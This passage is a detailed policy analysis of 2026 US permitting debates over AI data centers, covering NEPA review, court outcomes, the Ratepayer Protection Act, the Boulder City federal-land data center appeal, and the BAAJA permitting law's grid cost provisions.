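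Reviews of clean energy projects can also be slow. Zapatka and Landau found that full statements took a median of 33 months for low-carbon technologies, including transmission lines and nuclear plants, and 21 months for solar. Full statements that built on an earlier study of a whole region or program took a median of 593 days, compared with 1,087 for ordinary ones. The samples were small, and the comparison leaves out the time spent on the earlier study.

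None of these figures measures how much sooner a project would open with a shorter review. The Center for Progressive Reform, a research group that signed the April letter, argues that environmental reviews are rarely the main cause of delay. If a campus needs a two-year wetland study and a five-year grid connection, and both proceed at once, cutting the study to one year would not open the campus any sooner. But if the new power line itself is waiting for a four-year federal study, a shorter review could let the campus open earlier. The Center's argument is therefore more convincing for a typical data center than for a long transmission line.

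The administration has already found ways to shorten reviews. The White House's *Trump Administration NEPA Reforms* (2026) lists 195 categorical exclusions adopted since January 2025, along with emergency procedures that allow the Interior Department to permit energy and mineral projects in under 28 days.

### How often opponents win in court

Few NEPA decisions reach court. In *Measuring the NEPA Litigation Burden*, Ruple and Race (2020) examined 1,499 federal court opinions issued over 13 years and found that opponents had litigated about one decision in 450. Opponents challenge full environmental impact statements at a higher rate.

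Since the Supreme Court's *Seven County* ruling in May 2025, opponents have lost most of their cases. The table uses counts by the National Association of Environmental Professionals and by the law firm Carlton Fields in *NEPA* (2025). The last row comes from IAIA (2026), slides for a conference of the International Association for Impact Assessment.

| Cases counted | Agencies won | Source |
|---|---|---|
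| 32 appeals court decisions in 2025 | 72% | National Association of Environmental Professionals |
| 13 of those decisions, issued after *Seven County* | 92% | National Association of Environmental Professionals |
| 17 rulings on NEPA claims below the Supreme Court, from *Seven County* to 6 August 2025 | 82% | Carlton Fields |
| Appeals court decisions in 2026, up to the conference | 100% | IAIA |

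The groups are small, and some of the same cases may appear in more than one row. Win rates also depend on which cases opponents bring, and opponents are now choosing more carefully. Inside EPA's *Environmentalists Reassess NEPA Strategy After String Of Court Losses* (2025) quotes one opponent as saying "we're more cautious about the litigation we're bringing".

These results weaken the complaint about lawsuits, because the Supreme Court had made many of them much harder to win before Congress acted. The complaint still has some force, since a case can delay a developer by a year even if the agency eventually wins. Agencies can also still lose, and WilmerHale's *One Year After Seven County* (2026) warns that they remain vulnerable if they ignore obviously adjacent projects or skip the study of combined effects altogether. A gas plant beside the server halls might count as an adjacent project.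 The law firm expects this risk to decline as courts begin to apply the agencies' newer and looser procedures.

### What review has changed

*Quantifying the substantive influence of public comment* (Stava, Thogmartin and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence for the second premise. It examined 108 full environmental impact statements from a 22-year period and found that public comments led to substantive changes in 62 percent of them. Agencies revised their alternatives in 78 cases and credited public comments in 69 of those. They changed their plans for reducing harm in 45 cases and credited public comments in all of them.

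This is good evidence that officials take the comments into account. But the researchers relied on the agencies' own explanations, and a changed plan may not make a project much cleaner. They also studied only full statements, the longest and most public type of review. Residents usually have no chance to comment on a data center that gets a categorical exclusion.

For data centers, the clearest examples come from state law. In Pittsburg, California, the Center for Biological Diversity, one of the April letter's lead signatories, sued over the environmental report for a development that included a data center. According to BRG's *NIMBY Opposition to Data Center Siting*, the settlement commits the developers to run the data center entirely on renewable energy and cool it with recycled water. In June 2026, the Minnesota Court of Appeals ruled that a city had not justified skipping a full environmental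 impact statement for a data center, and sent the matter back.

The Pittsburg settlement addresses two of the harms in the April letter, so environmental review can improve a data center. But Congress could have rewritten NEPA completely without affecting either case.

### Would less review mean more harm?

Federal review can address some data center harms more directly than others. NEPA gives no federal agency control over retail electricity rates, and a county's water utility decides whether it can supply a data center. Air permits are the main control on exhaust from on-site turbines. Federal review applies more directly to wetlands and endangered species, which are often the reason a project needs a federal permit.

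Faster approval could raise or lower emissions. Quicker pipeline permits make it easier to burn gas, and quicker power line permits can help connect wind and solar farms. A general permitting law could speed up both, so its effect would depend on which projects it sped up most.

Review also does less to limit emissions than it used to. Environmentalists concede that they can no longer win by arguing that an agency must study a project's broad downstream effects on the climate, according to Inside EPA. The federal appeals court in Washington, DC upheld the approval of a gas pipeline serving the Tennessee Valley Authority, writing that after *Seven County* "the era of searching NEPA review is over", or at least should be (American College of Environmental Lawyers, 2025).

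The signatories have a stronger reply about public participation. Earthjustice's *Conservation, Environmental Justice, Tribal and Civil Rights Organizations Submit Comment Letter* quotes a coalition that opposed the administration's changes to NEPA as saying that the law "often provides the only opportunity for impacted people to participate" in decisions that affect them. On private land, residents also have zoning hearings, and they have used them. A tracker cited by Arnold & Porter counted 80 new local moratoria on data centers in June 2026, compared with 59 in all of 2025.

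The coalition's claim is much closer to the truth on federal land, where local zoning generally does not apply, and for interstate pipelines, whose routes FERC can approve over local objections. If an agency replaces a full environmental impact statement with a categorical exclusion in these cases, residents may lose both the information and their only formal chance to respond.

Short deadlines for lawsuits could make this worse. Earthjustice objected to the 90-day limit in the Protect American AI Act partly because developers use shell companies and nondisclosure agreements to keep their plans quiet. Residents who learn late which company is behind a project would have little time to find a lawyer and examine the permit.

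### The charge that donors fund the opposition

Three days after the April letter, Fox News reported that Power The Future had asked Congress to investigate the opposition. *Power the future sends letter to lawmakers over data* (Briceno, 2026) quoted the group's letter to Representative James Comer and Senator Rand Paul, both Kentucky Republicans, which alleged a "coordinated, billionaire-funded, and potentially foreign-backed political campaign" against data centers.

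The group's main evidence was its report *Manufactured Outrage*, which draws partly on tax filings. The filings show that the foundation of Hansjörg Wyss, a Swiss billionaire, gave $9.5 million in 2019 to the New Venture Fund, a large nonprofit that passes money to other groups. The fund gave $100,000 to the Sierra Club Foundation in 2023. A related organization, the Sixteen Thirty Fund, gave the Sierra Club $3.84 million in 2024. Food & Water Watch received $8.25 million in 2023 from two community foundations, probably through accounts that let donors stay anonymous.

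The filings show that wealthy donors support environmental groups, but not that the donors were paying for a campaign against data centers. Briceno noted that this was unclear. The New Venture Fund made grants to 823 US recipients in 2023, so Wyss's gift four years earlier is little evidence of what the Sierra Club did with its money.

Power The Future has better evidence of coordination. A Food & Water Watch organizer told Wired that New York's moratorium bill was "our idea", and Sierra Club chapters give local activists talking points. These examples show that national groups have shaped some local campaigns, though this is ordinary political organizing.

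They do not account for all the opposition. Power The Future's own figures show opponents disrupted $98 billion of projects in the second quarter of 2025, months before Food & Water Watch called for a national moratorium. According to TechRadar's *Republicans call on FBI to investigate anti-data center sentiment*, 55 percent of the politicians who had publicly opposed data center projects were Republicans. The report itself says residents' concerns about water and power bills "are legitimate".

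Briceno's article names eight organizations that Power The Future accused of spending money against data centers. Only one of them, Food & Water Watch, signed the April letter. Power The Future is not transparent about its own funding either. It criticizes the Sixteen Thirty Fund, a 501(c)(4) nonprofit, for having donors whom the law shields from disclosure, but its own *PTF Uncovers Billionaire-Funded Campaign to Sabotage America's AI and Technology Boom* describes Power The Future as a 501(c)(4) too.

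On 4 June, Guthrie and two other House Republicans took up the foreign-influence claim, citing this report and another by the Bitcoin Policy Institute, a think tank. They saw "strong evidence" of campaigns linked to China and asked the FBI director and the president's science advisers for a briefing. Portuondo (2026), in *Republicans probe China’s influence in data center opposition*, found that the two reports showed funding ties and similar messages, but no direct coordination between a foreign government and any US campaign.

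A July letter to the Justice Department from the Office of Rep. Gooden (2026) also cited an OpenAI report on China-linked influence operations that targeted American debates about AI. Such operations could exist without funding or directing any of the groups Power The Future accused.

Jim Walsh of Food & Water Watch called the House Republicans' claims "disingenuous attacks" tied to Big Tech, and said people opposed data centers because of rising energy bills, water use and pollution. Trump said "No, I'm not worried about it" when asked, on the day of the House letter, whether he was worried that China was funding the movement against data centers.

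## From the House bills of June to the first data center approved on federal land

On 23 June 2026, more than 200 groups signed a letter, organized by Food & Water Watch, asking the House Energy and Commerce Committee to reject seven bills on electricity costs and the grid. The signers included Friends of the Earth, Greenpeace and the Center for Biological Diversity, all of which had opposed fast-tracking in April. Food & Water Watch's *200+ Groups to Congress* (2026) describes the bills as an attempt to fast-track the financing, permitting and construction of hyperscale AI data centers.

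### The June package

Two of the bills were about customers' costs: the Ratepayer Protection Act (H.R. 9340) and the Protecting Families from AI Data Center Energy Costs Act (H.R. 6529). The other five, as their titles indicate, dealt with the grid:

- the Load Forecasting Enhancement Act (H.R. 9332), with predictions of electricity demand;
- the High-Capacity Grid Act (H.R. 6633), the Advanced Transmission Technology to Reduce Rates Act (H.R. 9335) and the Affordable Innovation for the Grid Act (H.R. 9339), with grid technology and capacity;
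- the Expanding Generator Interconnection Procedures Act, with connecting new power plants.

The groups objected to any policy that makes it "easier to accommodate growth in data center demand" while leaving the public exposed to the costs. Their objection goes further than the April letter, which opposed faster approvals but also asked Congress to make data centers pay a fair share, and is closer to the position of the more than 520 organizations that had called for a national moratorium earlier in June. More grid capacity does make it easier to connect data centers, but better forecasts could also save customers money, since PJM has been buying capacity for data centers that may never open.

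The Ratepayer Protection Act soon became the most prominent of the seven. Mitch Jones of Food & Water Watch called it "an egregious handout to Big Tech". The committee approved it that month, 52 to 0.

### The Ratepayer Protection Act

The bill would amend the Public Utility Regulatory Policies Act of 1978, which Congress has used to make states consider new electricity policies without forcing them to adopt any. States would have to consider a standard requiring data centers to pay for the grid upgrades they need, according to Roll Call's *Bill aimed at voter anger over data centers passes House* (2026). The bill would not change any permit, so the criticism about fast-tracking does not fit it well.

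The charge that it would do little for households is stronger. In the earlier example of a utility adding a 500-megawatt data center, a household pays $150 more a year if the data center covers only half the cost of its new equipment. Regulators in that state could consider the federal standard, reject it and leave the $150 on the bill. Even a state that adopted the standard could do little about wholesale prices, which cause much of the increase in PJM's region.

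The bill originally covered any customer whose peak demand was high enough, which could have included steel mills. The committee limited it to facilities that use electricity mainly for computing and data storage, and the American Iron and Steel Institute then dropped its objections. The bill now treats data centers as a separate kind of customer, much as the April signatories had proposed, but it leaves the decision to the states.

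The House passed it on 16 September by 417 votes to 3, under a procedure that requires a two-thirds majority. The three votes against, which the June letter had asked for, came from the Democrats Summer Lee, Rashida Tlaib and Delia Ramirez. The sponsors, Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, and Kathy Castor, a Florida Democrat, both faced competitive elections in November. In a University of Massachusetts Amherst poll of 1,000 people in late August, 65 percent of respondents, and 52 percent of Republicans, said they would oppose an AI data center in their community.

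Speaker of the House Mike Johnson's *House Republicans Pass the Ratepayer Protection Act* (2026) presents the bill as a way to ensure that companies, not families, pay for the power and upgrades their data centers need. Outside experts expected less. Allison Clements, a former FERC commissioner, told Roll Call that the bill usefully signaled support for what states were already doing but would have limited direct effect. Howland's *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts* (2026) reports that the research firm ClearView Energy Partners thought the bill would "largely reinforce" the states' own move toward special rates for large customers.

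Senate Majority Leader John Thune thought the Senate might pass the bill before the elections. With little floor time left, he would probably have needed unanimous consent, which a single senator can deny. Martin Heinrich, the New Mexico Democrat who was also negotiating the Senate permitting bill, blocked the bill on 17 September because he considered it too weak, CBS News' *Senate Democrat blocks House-passed bill to shield Americans* (2026) reported. His objection also denied a pre-election success to Jon Husted, the Ohio Republican who sponsored the Senate version and was in a close race.

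As an alternative, Heinrich proposed a bill he had introduced over the summer. It would require AI companies and other large customers to finance the grid infrastructure they need in exchange for reliable transmission service. This would protect other customers more firmly than a standard that states can reject, but it would also help data centers get power, which the groups behind the June letter did not want. Congress returned to the question of cost in BAAJA, which has its own rule.

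### What the must-pass bills could carry

The House passed the ratepayer bill in a separate vote, but the April signatories had been more worried about provisions inside larger bills. The table gives one way each must-pass bill they named could speed up data centers. These are examples of what Congress could do, not a list of what members have proposed.

| Bill | Possible provision |
|---|---|
| National Defense Authorization Act | Make it easier to lease land on military bases for data centers |
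| Appropriations | Stop an agency from spending money to enforce a rule, usually for one year |
| Water Resources Development Act | Change how the Army Corps of Engineers handles Section 404 permits |
| Farm Bill | Create new NEPA exclusions in national forests, for instance for power lines |
| Second reconciliation bill | Offer faster environmental reviews for a fee |

The last example has a precedent. Senate rules make it hard to change permitting law through reconciliation, but Republicans did so in 2025 by tying the change to a fee that raises revenue. A developer that pays 125 percent of the expected cost of a NEPA study can get an environmental assessment within 180 days or a full environmental impact statement within a year, about half the normal limits. The developer of a data center that needs a federal study could use this option.

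Members can still try to add a data center provision to any unfinished bill until this Congress ends in early January 2027.

### A solar permit becomes a data center permit

Two days after the groups' June letter became public, the Bureau of Land Management approved a data center on 88.5 acres of federal land in Boulder City, Nevada, a town of fewer than 15,000 people. A spokesperson told News From The States that this is the only site where the bureau has approved a data center right-of-way.

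The developer, Townsite Solar 2, belongs to a Houston energy company. In 2023 the bureau gave the developer permission to build a small solar farm with batteries on the site, after holding an online public meeting and receiving 12 public comments. The developer did not build it, and in November 2025 asked the bureau to change the permit to cover a data center.

Two months later, the developer also applied to the city to build on city land nearby. The planning commission voted against the application in May. The company withdrew it before the city council could make the final decision and turned to the federal site, less than half a mile away, according to *Nevada town battles Trump admin over data center* (Plautz, 2026). The federal site is inside the city limits, but the company did not need the city's zoning approval to build there.

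The bureau approved the change without a new environmental study by using a determination of NEPA adequacy, a document in which officials conclude that an existing study covers a new proposal. Plautz reports that the bureau typically uses one for a similar project on the same site, such as a larger cattle enclosure or more drilling at an approved oil field. Officials concluded that the data center was "substantially the same" as the solar farm.

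The Bureau of Land Management's *Approved Decision of Townsite Data Center* describes the approval as consistent with Executive Order 14318, Trump's order on data center permits. The order could not exempt the bureau from NEPA, however.

The table compares the two projects, mainly using figures from the challengers' appeal, the Center for Biological Diversity's *Notice of Appeal and Petition for Stay* (2026). An acre-foot is about 326,000 gallons.

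| | Solar farm studied in 2023 | Data center approved in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Generates up to 19 MW | Uses up to 167 MW |
| Batteries | Up to 35 MW | 70 MW |
| Construction time | 12 months | 18 months |
| Water for construction | 25 acre-feet | Up to 500,000 gallons a day |
| Water for operation | 2–3 acre-feet a year | About 2,000 gallons a day |
| Public comment | Yes | No |

The bureau's comparison was reasonable on some points. Both projects would occupy about the same amount of land and destroy habitat of the threatened Mojave desert tortoise. Our Public Lands and Waters, which opposes the data center, acknowledges that either project would have closed the land to the public. The data center would use about 2.2 acre-feet of water a year to operate, which is within the range in the 2023 study. Filling its sealed cooling system would take a one-time addition of up to 1.2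 acre-feet.

The Center for Biological Diversity estimates that building the data center would take more than 560 acre-feet of water, over 20 times as much as the solar farm. The estimate assumes that builders would use 500,000 gallons every day for a year, which may be too high. Even if they used that much on only one day in ten, they would need more than twice the amount in the 2023 study. The developer planned to get the water from the city's wastewater plant or, if that was not possible, from commercial sources within 50 miles.

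The older study also could not cover effects that a solar farm does not have, such as noise from cooling equipment and exhaust from backup generators. The data center's peak demand would be more than three times the city's. The developer planned to buy that power on the open market and bring it from a nearby substation, without using the city's electricity network.

### The appeal

Boulder City's council voted unanimously to appeal. The Sierra Club and the Center for Biological Diversity, a lead signatory of the April letter, filed a separate appeal on 27 July. Both appeals went to the Interior Board of Land Appeals, a panel of administrative judges in the Interior Department, the bureau's parent department. Opponents of a bureau decision can appeal to the board before suing in federal court or instead of suing.

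The challengers also asked for a stay, an order that suspends an approval during the appeal. They had to show that:

- they were likely to win;
- they would soon suffer harm that could not be undone;
- that harm outweighed the harm of a delay to the developer;
- a stay was in the public interest.

They relied partly on an earlier case about a similar shortcut. The bureau had tried to use a general oil and gas study for a drilling method with different and larger effects. The board rejected this, and a federal appeals court upheld the board's decision.

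Administrative Judge David Gunter granted the stay on 1 September. He wrote that the projects were "fundamentally dissimilar in ways that affect the environment", according to Boulder City Review's *Judge halts construction of embattled Boulder City data center on public land*. He also noted that no bureau document had ever analyzed the environmental harms of a data center. Officials at other sites cannot declare an older study adequate if the bureau has never done a relevant one. Once the bureau has studied one data center properly, it may be able to rely on that study for similar projects nearby.

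*Federal Government Stays First Data Center Project on Federal Lands* (2026), a note by the energy-industry law firm Beatty Wozniak, gives an example of how the bureau made the projects look alike. Officials described the construction time of both as "12 to 18 months". The solar farm would have taken 12 months and the data center 18, so the range hid a 50 percent increase. The firm adds that the board considered the national priority given to AI but held the data center to the same NEPA standard as a pipeline or an oil field.

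The developer had warned that a stay would hurt the project's standing in the market and pressure the company to abandon it. Gunter gave more weight to the permanent harm to people who use the desert for recreation. He also found that the city's possible loss of $2.3 million a year in tax revenue outweighed a temporary harm to the company.

The decision is compatible with the deference *Seven County* requires, because the bureau had not studied this data center at all. Counts of court rulings after *Seven County* do not include successful challenges like this one, because the board is not a court.

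### After the stay

The board suspended the approval without finding the site unsuitable for a data center. NEPA would allow the bureau to do a proper study and approve the same project again. Ethan Blevins of the Pacific Legal Foundation, a libertarian law firm, told the Boulder City Review that officials could supplement the assessment, take comments and "go forward regardless of local opposition". Beatty Wozniak agrees that the permit failed because of the bureau's process, not the project's design.

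A new study could still be useful because the bureau would have to examine the generators, the noise and the demand for construction water, and it could ask the developer to reduce them. The city could comment but not veto the project. Local rules already provide some environmental protection. The Southern Nevada Water Authority bans evaporative cooling in new developments, and the developer chose a closed-loop, air-cooled system that complies.

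After the stay, the developer promised a "comprehensive environmental review" covering water use, wildlife, construction and operations, according to KTNV's *Feds pause Boulder City data center project*. The company may be able to write much of the bureau's study itself, because in February 2026 the Interior Department expanded the use of documents prepared by applicants.

The shortcut probably caused much of this project's delay. If the bureau had started an ordinary environmental assessment when it received the application in November 2025, the normal one-year limit would have run out in November 2026. By then, the project had been on hold for over two months, and Beatty Wozniak advises developers and lenders to allow 12 to 24 months for such an appeal. Supporters of faster permitting can still point to the developer's warning as evidence that a delay may end a project the government could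 lawfully approve.

The opponents had expected to wait even longer. Before the stay, Patrick Donnelly of the Center for Biological Diversity called the board "a graveyard for administrative procedures" and said his group's appeals could take half a decade (Boulder City Review, *Loophole lets data center evade public's scrutiny*). The board agreed to speed up this case. It combined the city's appeal with the environmental groups' and ordered the bureau to respond by 21 September (Solis, 2026, *Judge halts data center construction on public land*).

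The case could affect much more land, since the federal government manages about 80 percent of Nevada and the bureau is considering other data centers there. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Appeal Halts Public Lands Data Center in Nevada Before Construction Begins* (2026) claims that the ruling will ensure "rigorous environmental review" of those proposals. That overstates the ruling's effect, because a stay is preliminary and the bureau could choose a short assessment over a full environmental impact statement. But the ruling does give officials good reason not to present another data center as a solar farm.

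Politicians have also started to respond. In July, Dina Titus, the Democrat who represents Boulder City in Congress, was working on a bill to stop the bureau from putting data centers on land it had approved for other projects. In August, a committee of Nevada legislators agreed to draft a bill for the 2027 session that would consider a statewide pause on data centers and reduce their tax breaks.

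On 2 December, the day before Trump signed BAAJA, Scripps News' *First-ever data center proposed on US public land tests oversight rules* (2026) still described the Boulder City data center as a proposal under legal and environmental scrutiny.

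## What the December 2026 permitting law changes for data centers

BAAJA changes federal permitting for power lines, pipelines, mines and many other projects, and only a small part of it deals specifically with data centers. It directly speeds up approval for data centers that need a federal permit or federal land. For the many that need neither, it mainly helps them get power sooner. It also makes large data centers pay more for using the grid.

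Capito, Whitehouse, Heinrich and Mike Lee, a Utah Republican, introduced the bill as S. 5653 on 30 September 2026, according to the U.S. Senate's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (2026). The Environmental Policy Innovation Center's *What's in the Senate permitting bill* dates the manager's amendment, a package of changes from the senators steering the bill, to 7 November. The Senate then put the text into H.R. 2347, a House tax bill, so the permitting law also exempts from income tax some damages from lawsuits over sexual acts. Several of the most detailed analyses predate the manager's amendment, which may have changed some of what they describe.

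### Environmental reviews

Congress narrowed the types of federal action that trigger NEPA and exempted more projects from review, according to *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026*, a summary of the Senate-passed text by the legislative tracker LegiList. Fewer projects will also trigger review under the National Historic Preservation Act, which requires federal agencies to consider how their decisions affect historic places, including sites important to tribes.

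The September bill also sped up the reviews that remained. According to Skeete, in *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026*, a summary for the civics education site TeenCivics, it gave agencies 21 days to choose a lead agency for a review. It set one-year permit deadlines for more than 40 types of energy project and let developers sue over delays. A data center uses energy rather than producing it, so those deadlines probably help its pipeline or power line more than its server halls.

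Earthjustice's *Guide to the Impacts of the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (2026) objects that the September bill amended several statutes to stop agencies from considering new information. Suppose a developer applies to build on a wetland and, six months later, a new flood map shows the site protects a town downstream. Under such a rule, officials might have to ignore the map. Supporters favor the restriction because a developer would not have to restart a study whenever new research appeared.

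The law changes three parts of the Clean Water Act that matter to data centers:

- The Army Corps of Engineers has limited time to review a Section 404 permit.
- States and tribes have a narrower scope of review when they certify a project under Section 401.
- Discharge permits, which have lasted at most five years, can last longer.

The Section 401 change could matter most to a state that wants to use a small wetland permit to regulate a large campus. If the state can consider only the filling of the wetland, it cannot use its certification to set conditions on runoff from roofs and roads elsewhere on the site. It would have to rely on its own water laws to regulate that runoff.

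The change to discharge permits affects some data centers on private farmland that need no federal permit, because states usually issue discharge permits. Regulators can regularly tighten the limits when permits are renewed. Longer permits may therefore delay new limits when a river dries up or becomes more polluted.

The law also shortens some steps of endangered species review, but it appears to leave air permits unchanged. The official record of S. 5653 lists only one Clean Air Act section that the bill cites, the act's opening section, and LegiList's summary of the Senate-passed text mentions no change to air permits. A developer installing gas turbines therefore still faces New Source Review, although the EPA is loosening those rules separately.

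### Lawsuits and lasting permits

The September bill gave opponents 150 days to bring an environmental lawsuit, instead of the usual six years, and stopped judges from halting most projects while an agency fixed a faulty review. *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (S. 5653)* (2026), a summary by the conservative clean energy group ClearPath Action, describes the bill as building on the SPEED Act, which had the same 150-day limit, and another House bill, the PERMIT Act. The group supports the court limits because they stop years of lawsuits from killing projects agencies have already approved.

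Organized opponents may be able to meet the 150-day deadline. The Sierra Club and the Center for Biological Diversity filed their appeal over the Boulder City data center about a month after its approval. Residents who learn about a project late, or who first have to find a lawyer and raise money, are more likely to miss the deadline.

Under the limit on judges, even when opponents sue on time and win, the developer can usually keep building while the agency corrects its study, as under the SPEED Act. Developers will have less reason to settle lawsuits because opponents can no longer threaten a long delay.

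BAAJA also protects permits from later administrations, as renewable energy companies had wanted the SPEED Act to do. But Earthjustice points out that the September bill covered all kinds of projects with "non-Federal sponsors", including data centers on public land. A future president could cancel a data center's lease on federal land only under narrow exceptions.

According to Earthjustice, none of those exceptions covered a permit that a later administration found to have been unlawful from the start. If nobody sued within the 150-day deadline and officials discovered the violation in the second year, the courts and the agency might both be unable to cancel the permit. ClearPath Action sees this durability as the main benefit for investors, who need to know that a permit will survive the next election.

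### Power lines and gas pipelines

Congress expanded FERC's backstop siting authority, its power to approve interstate power lines. Previously, FERC could generally approve a line only within corridors the Energy Department had designated, and only after a state had refused the line or failed to decide within a year. According to the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' fact sheet on the September bill, *Heinrich Outlines How Bipartisan American Affordability & Jobs Act Will Deliver Cheaper Energy*, FERC can now process an application while the states are still reviewing it. If each review takes two years, running them at the same time saves up to two years.

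The fact sheet also describes new requirements for planning transmission lines within and between regions. A plan is little use unless the regions agree on who pays, and states often object to paying for a line that mainly serves their neighbors. Representative Josh Harder, a California Democrat, called the cost-sharing rules "by far probably the most important part of this bill" (DiGangi, 2026, *BAAJA gives federal regulators ‘bigger hammer’ to break transmission blocks*).

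New lines will take years even with faster permits, but other requirements could help sooner. Grid operators must use automated systems to study requests to connect new power plants, and must adopt grid-enhancing technologies, such as sensors and controls that let existing lines carry more power. Wholesale markets must admit virtual power plants, which are groups of small sources, such as home batteries, that a company operates together. If a data center needs more capacity in only a few hours of the year, these sources may be quicker to add than a new gas plant.

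Earthjustice, which opposed the law, calls the energy reforms transformative and necessary for clean power. *Transmission lines are the big winner of new permitting reform bill* (St. John, 2026) reports that other environmental groups fighting BAAJA also consider its grid reforms vital to US climate goals. The two sides disagree mostly about what Congress accepted in exchange.

The law also makes it easier to supply gas and develop geothermal power. Kircher and Cha (2026) write in *BAAJA, data centers, and (un)affordability* that the law reduces costs and delays for data centers that want to connect to gas pipelines and generate their own power. LegiList reports that it removes federal permit requirements for onshore oil and gas drilling on nonfederal land. The Bureau of Land Management must decide on geothermal drilling permits within 60 days, and low-impact geothermal exploration needs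 no additional environmental review. These geothermal changes could help data center projects like Google's in Utah.

Faster permits probably matter more for power lines than for pipelines, because lines have taken much longer to approve. But a developer who wants power in 2028 cannot wait for a line that will open in 2034, so gas may benefit before wind and solar do.

### How much data centers must pay for transmission

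Section 2107 of the law directs FERC to protect other customers from the costs of "certain large computational loads", which mainly means data centers. FERC's June 2026 order to PJM had left part of this problem open. Ratepayer advocates from five states complained that the order failed to address who pays for network upgrades, according to *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs* (Howland, 2026). Network upgrades are improvements to the shared grid, such as a larger transformer needed because of a data center 50 miles away.

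The law requires utilities to charge data centers more for transmission and use the extra money to lower other customers' transmission charges, according to *Grid Funding from Data Centers in BAAJA* (Goggin, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026). Evergreen Action likewise describes a charge higher than the costs a data center adds to the grid. Heinrich's fact sheet instead describes data centers paying for "all of their associated transmission costs", which can be much less.

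In the earlier example, a utility that sells 10 terawatt-hours a year gains a 500-megawatt data center that uses another 4. Suppose $200 million of the utility's $1 billion in fixed costs goes to transmission, and $60 million of the $300 million in new equipment is for power lines. The table shows three ways to charge the data center, with the cost of shared lines split according to annual electricity use. FERC's actual rates may use a different measure, such as demand at peak hours.

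| What the data center pays for | Data center's transmission charge | Household's yearly transmission cost |
|---|---|---|
| No data center | – | $200 |
| The same rate as everyone else | $74 million | $186 |
| Only the new lines | $60 million | $200 |
| The new lines and a normal share of the old ones | $117 million | $143 |

If the data center pays only for the new lines, the household pays the same as before, which is slightly worse for it than charging everyone the same rate. If the data center pays for all of its new lines and part of the cost of the old ones, the household saves $57 a year. Of the three methods, this is the closest to what Evergreen Action and Goggin and colleagues describe.

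Goggin and colleagues estimate that data centers could pay $55 billion in transmission costs under the law, $35 billion more than under current policy. The estimate comes from Grid Strategies, a consulting firm that promotes grid expansion, and the philanthropic organization Arnold Ventures supported the work. The total would fall if companies canceled projects or ran campuses entirely on their own gas power, and it also depends on how FERC writes the rule.

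The extra $35 billion would be $3.5 billion a year over ten years. If utilities divided that evenly among all other US electricity sales, a household using 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year would save about $9 a year. Households near large data centers might save more. For comparison, PJM's market monitor attributed $6.3 billion of capacity charges in its region to data centers in a single year.

The new data center charge will also take time. FERC is still working through its cases on large loads at six grid operators, and BAAJA adds work on power line permits, planning rules and the charge. The main question for FERC is how to prioritize the new work, according to *What does BAAJA mean for FERC?* (McCarthy, 2026).

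### Why household bills may not fall much

Kircher, an engineer at Purdue University, and Cha, who teaches environmental studies at the University of California, Santa Cruz, sent congressional staff a memo titled *BAAJA Data Center Provisions Have Few Affordability Benefits* (Cha and Kircher, 2026). They predict "little or no affordability benefit", mainly because the law's clear instructions to FERC cover only transmission, about 15 percent of a retail electricity bill. For the other 85 percent, they argue, the law mostly describes voluntary steps for states.

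In the example above, the household saves $57 on transmission. But the utility also needs $240 million a year for new power plants. If state regulators let the data center pay only half of that, the household pays $120 more for the plants, and its total bill is $63 higher than before the data center opened. Under the old rules, with the data center paying half the cost of all new equipment, the increase would have been $150.

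The state part of the law contains a "Ratepayer Protection Floor", which supporters and critics describe differently. Evergreen Action presents it as minimum safeguards, stronger than many states have now, that would keep families from paying if a data center closes early or never opens. But Goggin and colleagues, who are sympathetic to the law, describe the floor as policies that "could be implemented by states". That supports Kircher and Cha's view that much of the protection is optional.

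In the earlier example, a developer's cancellation left each household paying $300 more a year, about $60 for power lines and $240 for power plants. Even if FERC protected customers from the entire cost of the lines, they would still need a state rule, such as an exit fee, to avoid paying for the plants. BAAJA's transmission charge is stronger than the standard in the House's Ratepayer Protection Act, which Heinrich had blocked as too weak, but the two may offer similar protection against power plant costs.

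Section 2107 also covers only electricity. A gas utility that extends a pipeline to a data center could still spread the cost among its residential customers. They could also pay more for gas if data centers drive up the wholesale price. This gap matters because building gas plants for data centers is one of the industry's main responses to slow grid connections.

Kircher and Cha cite estimates by the research groups Resources for the Future and Rhodium Group that BAAJA as a whole will lower residential electricity bills by $3 to $6 a month, though not for years. They expect customers not to notice, which is fair for any single month, because weather and inflation change bills by as much. Over a year, though, customers would save $36 to $72, or about 3 to 5 percent of the $1,400 annual bill in the example, which is a small saving but not zero. It would offset only part of the $16 a month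 that Zhou and colleagues forecast data centers could add to bills in Texas.

The Senate has passed a separate bill that would exempt some data centers from the ratepayer protections, according to *House Oppose Exemptions to Data Center Ratepayer Protections* (2026), a draft letter asking House leaders to block the bill.

### Will more data centers build their own gas plants?

Kircher and Cha warn that some developers will respond to a higher grid charge by installing inefficient gas turbines on site, and they find nothing in the law to prevent it. Evergreen Action expects the law to discourage on-site gas. It notes that developers have proposed about 90 gigawatts of on-site gas plants because they cannot get grid power soon enough, and argues that building power lines faster will remove that reason.

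In the example, the strictest method charges the data center $43 million a year more than the ordinary rate, or about 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour. That is noticeable but small for a campus that costs billions of dollars, and a developer would probably pay it to open a year sooner. This would favor Evergreen Action's argument in the long run.

Over the next few years, a company choosing a power source will compare a gas plant it can order right away with a transmission line that still needs a route, permits and construction. The law may make the pipeline to that plant easier to approve and grid service more expensive. Both changes would encourage on-site gas until the new lines open, and a plant built in the meantime can run for decades. In *5 Things You Didn't Know About BAAJA and Data Centers*, a trade press article, Vincent (2026) wrote that the law could change data center companies' on-site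 power strategies and their negotiations with utilities.

### Help for communities

BAAJA requires the federal government to provide technical help to communities and local governments evaluating a data center. For instance, a rural county with one part-time planner could have an engineer check a developer's claims about water demand or generator noise. This help responds to the shortage of planning staff that Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues describe in the places where developers now want to build.

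But advice does not give a county any new power to reject or regulate a project. Kircher and Cha object that the law does not protect residents from a data center's air pollution, noise or water use, and that it removes opportunities for them to comment under federal environmental laws. The help will be most useful where local officials control zoning and can act on what they learn, and least useful on federal land, where they generally have no zoning authority.

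### The same campus under the new law

The 500-megawatt campus from the opening section needs different approvals on private farmland, private land with wetlands, and federal land. The table shows what the new law changes at each site, assuming the final law kept the details of the September bill.

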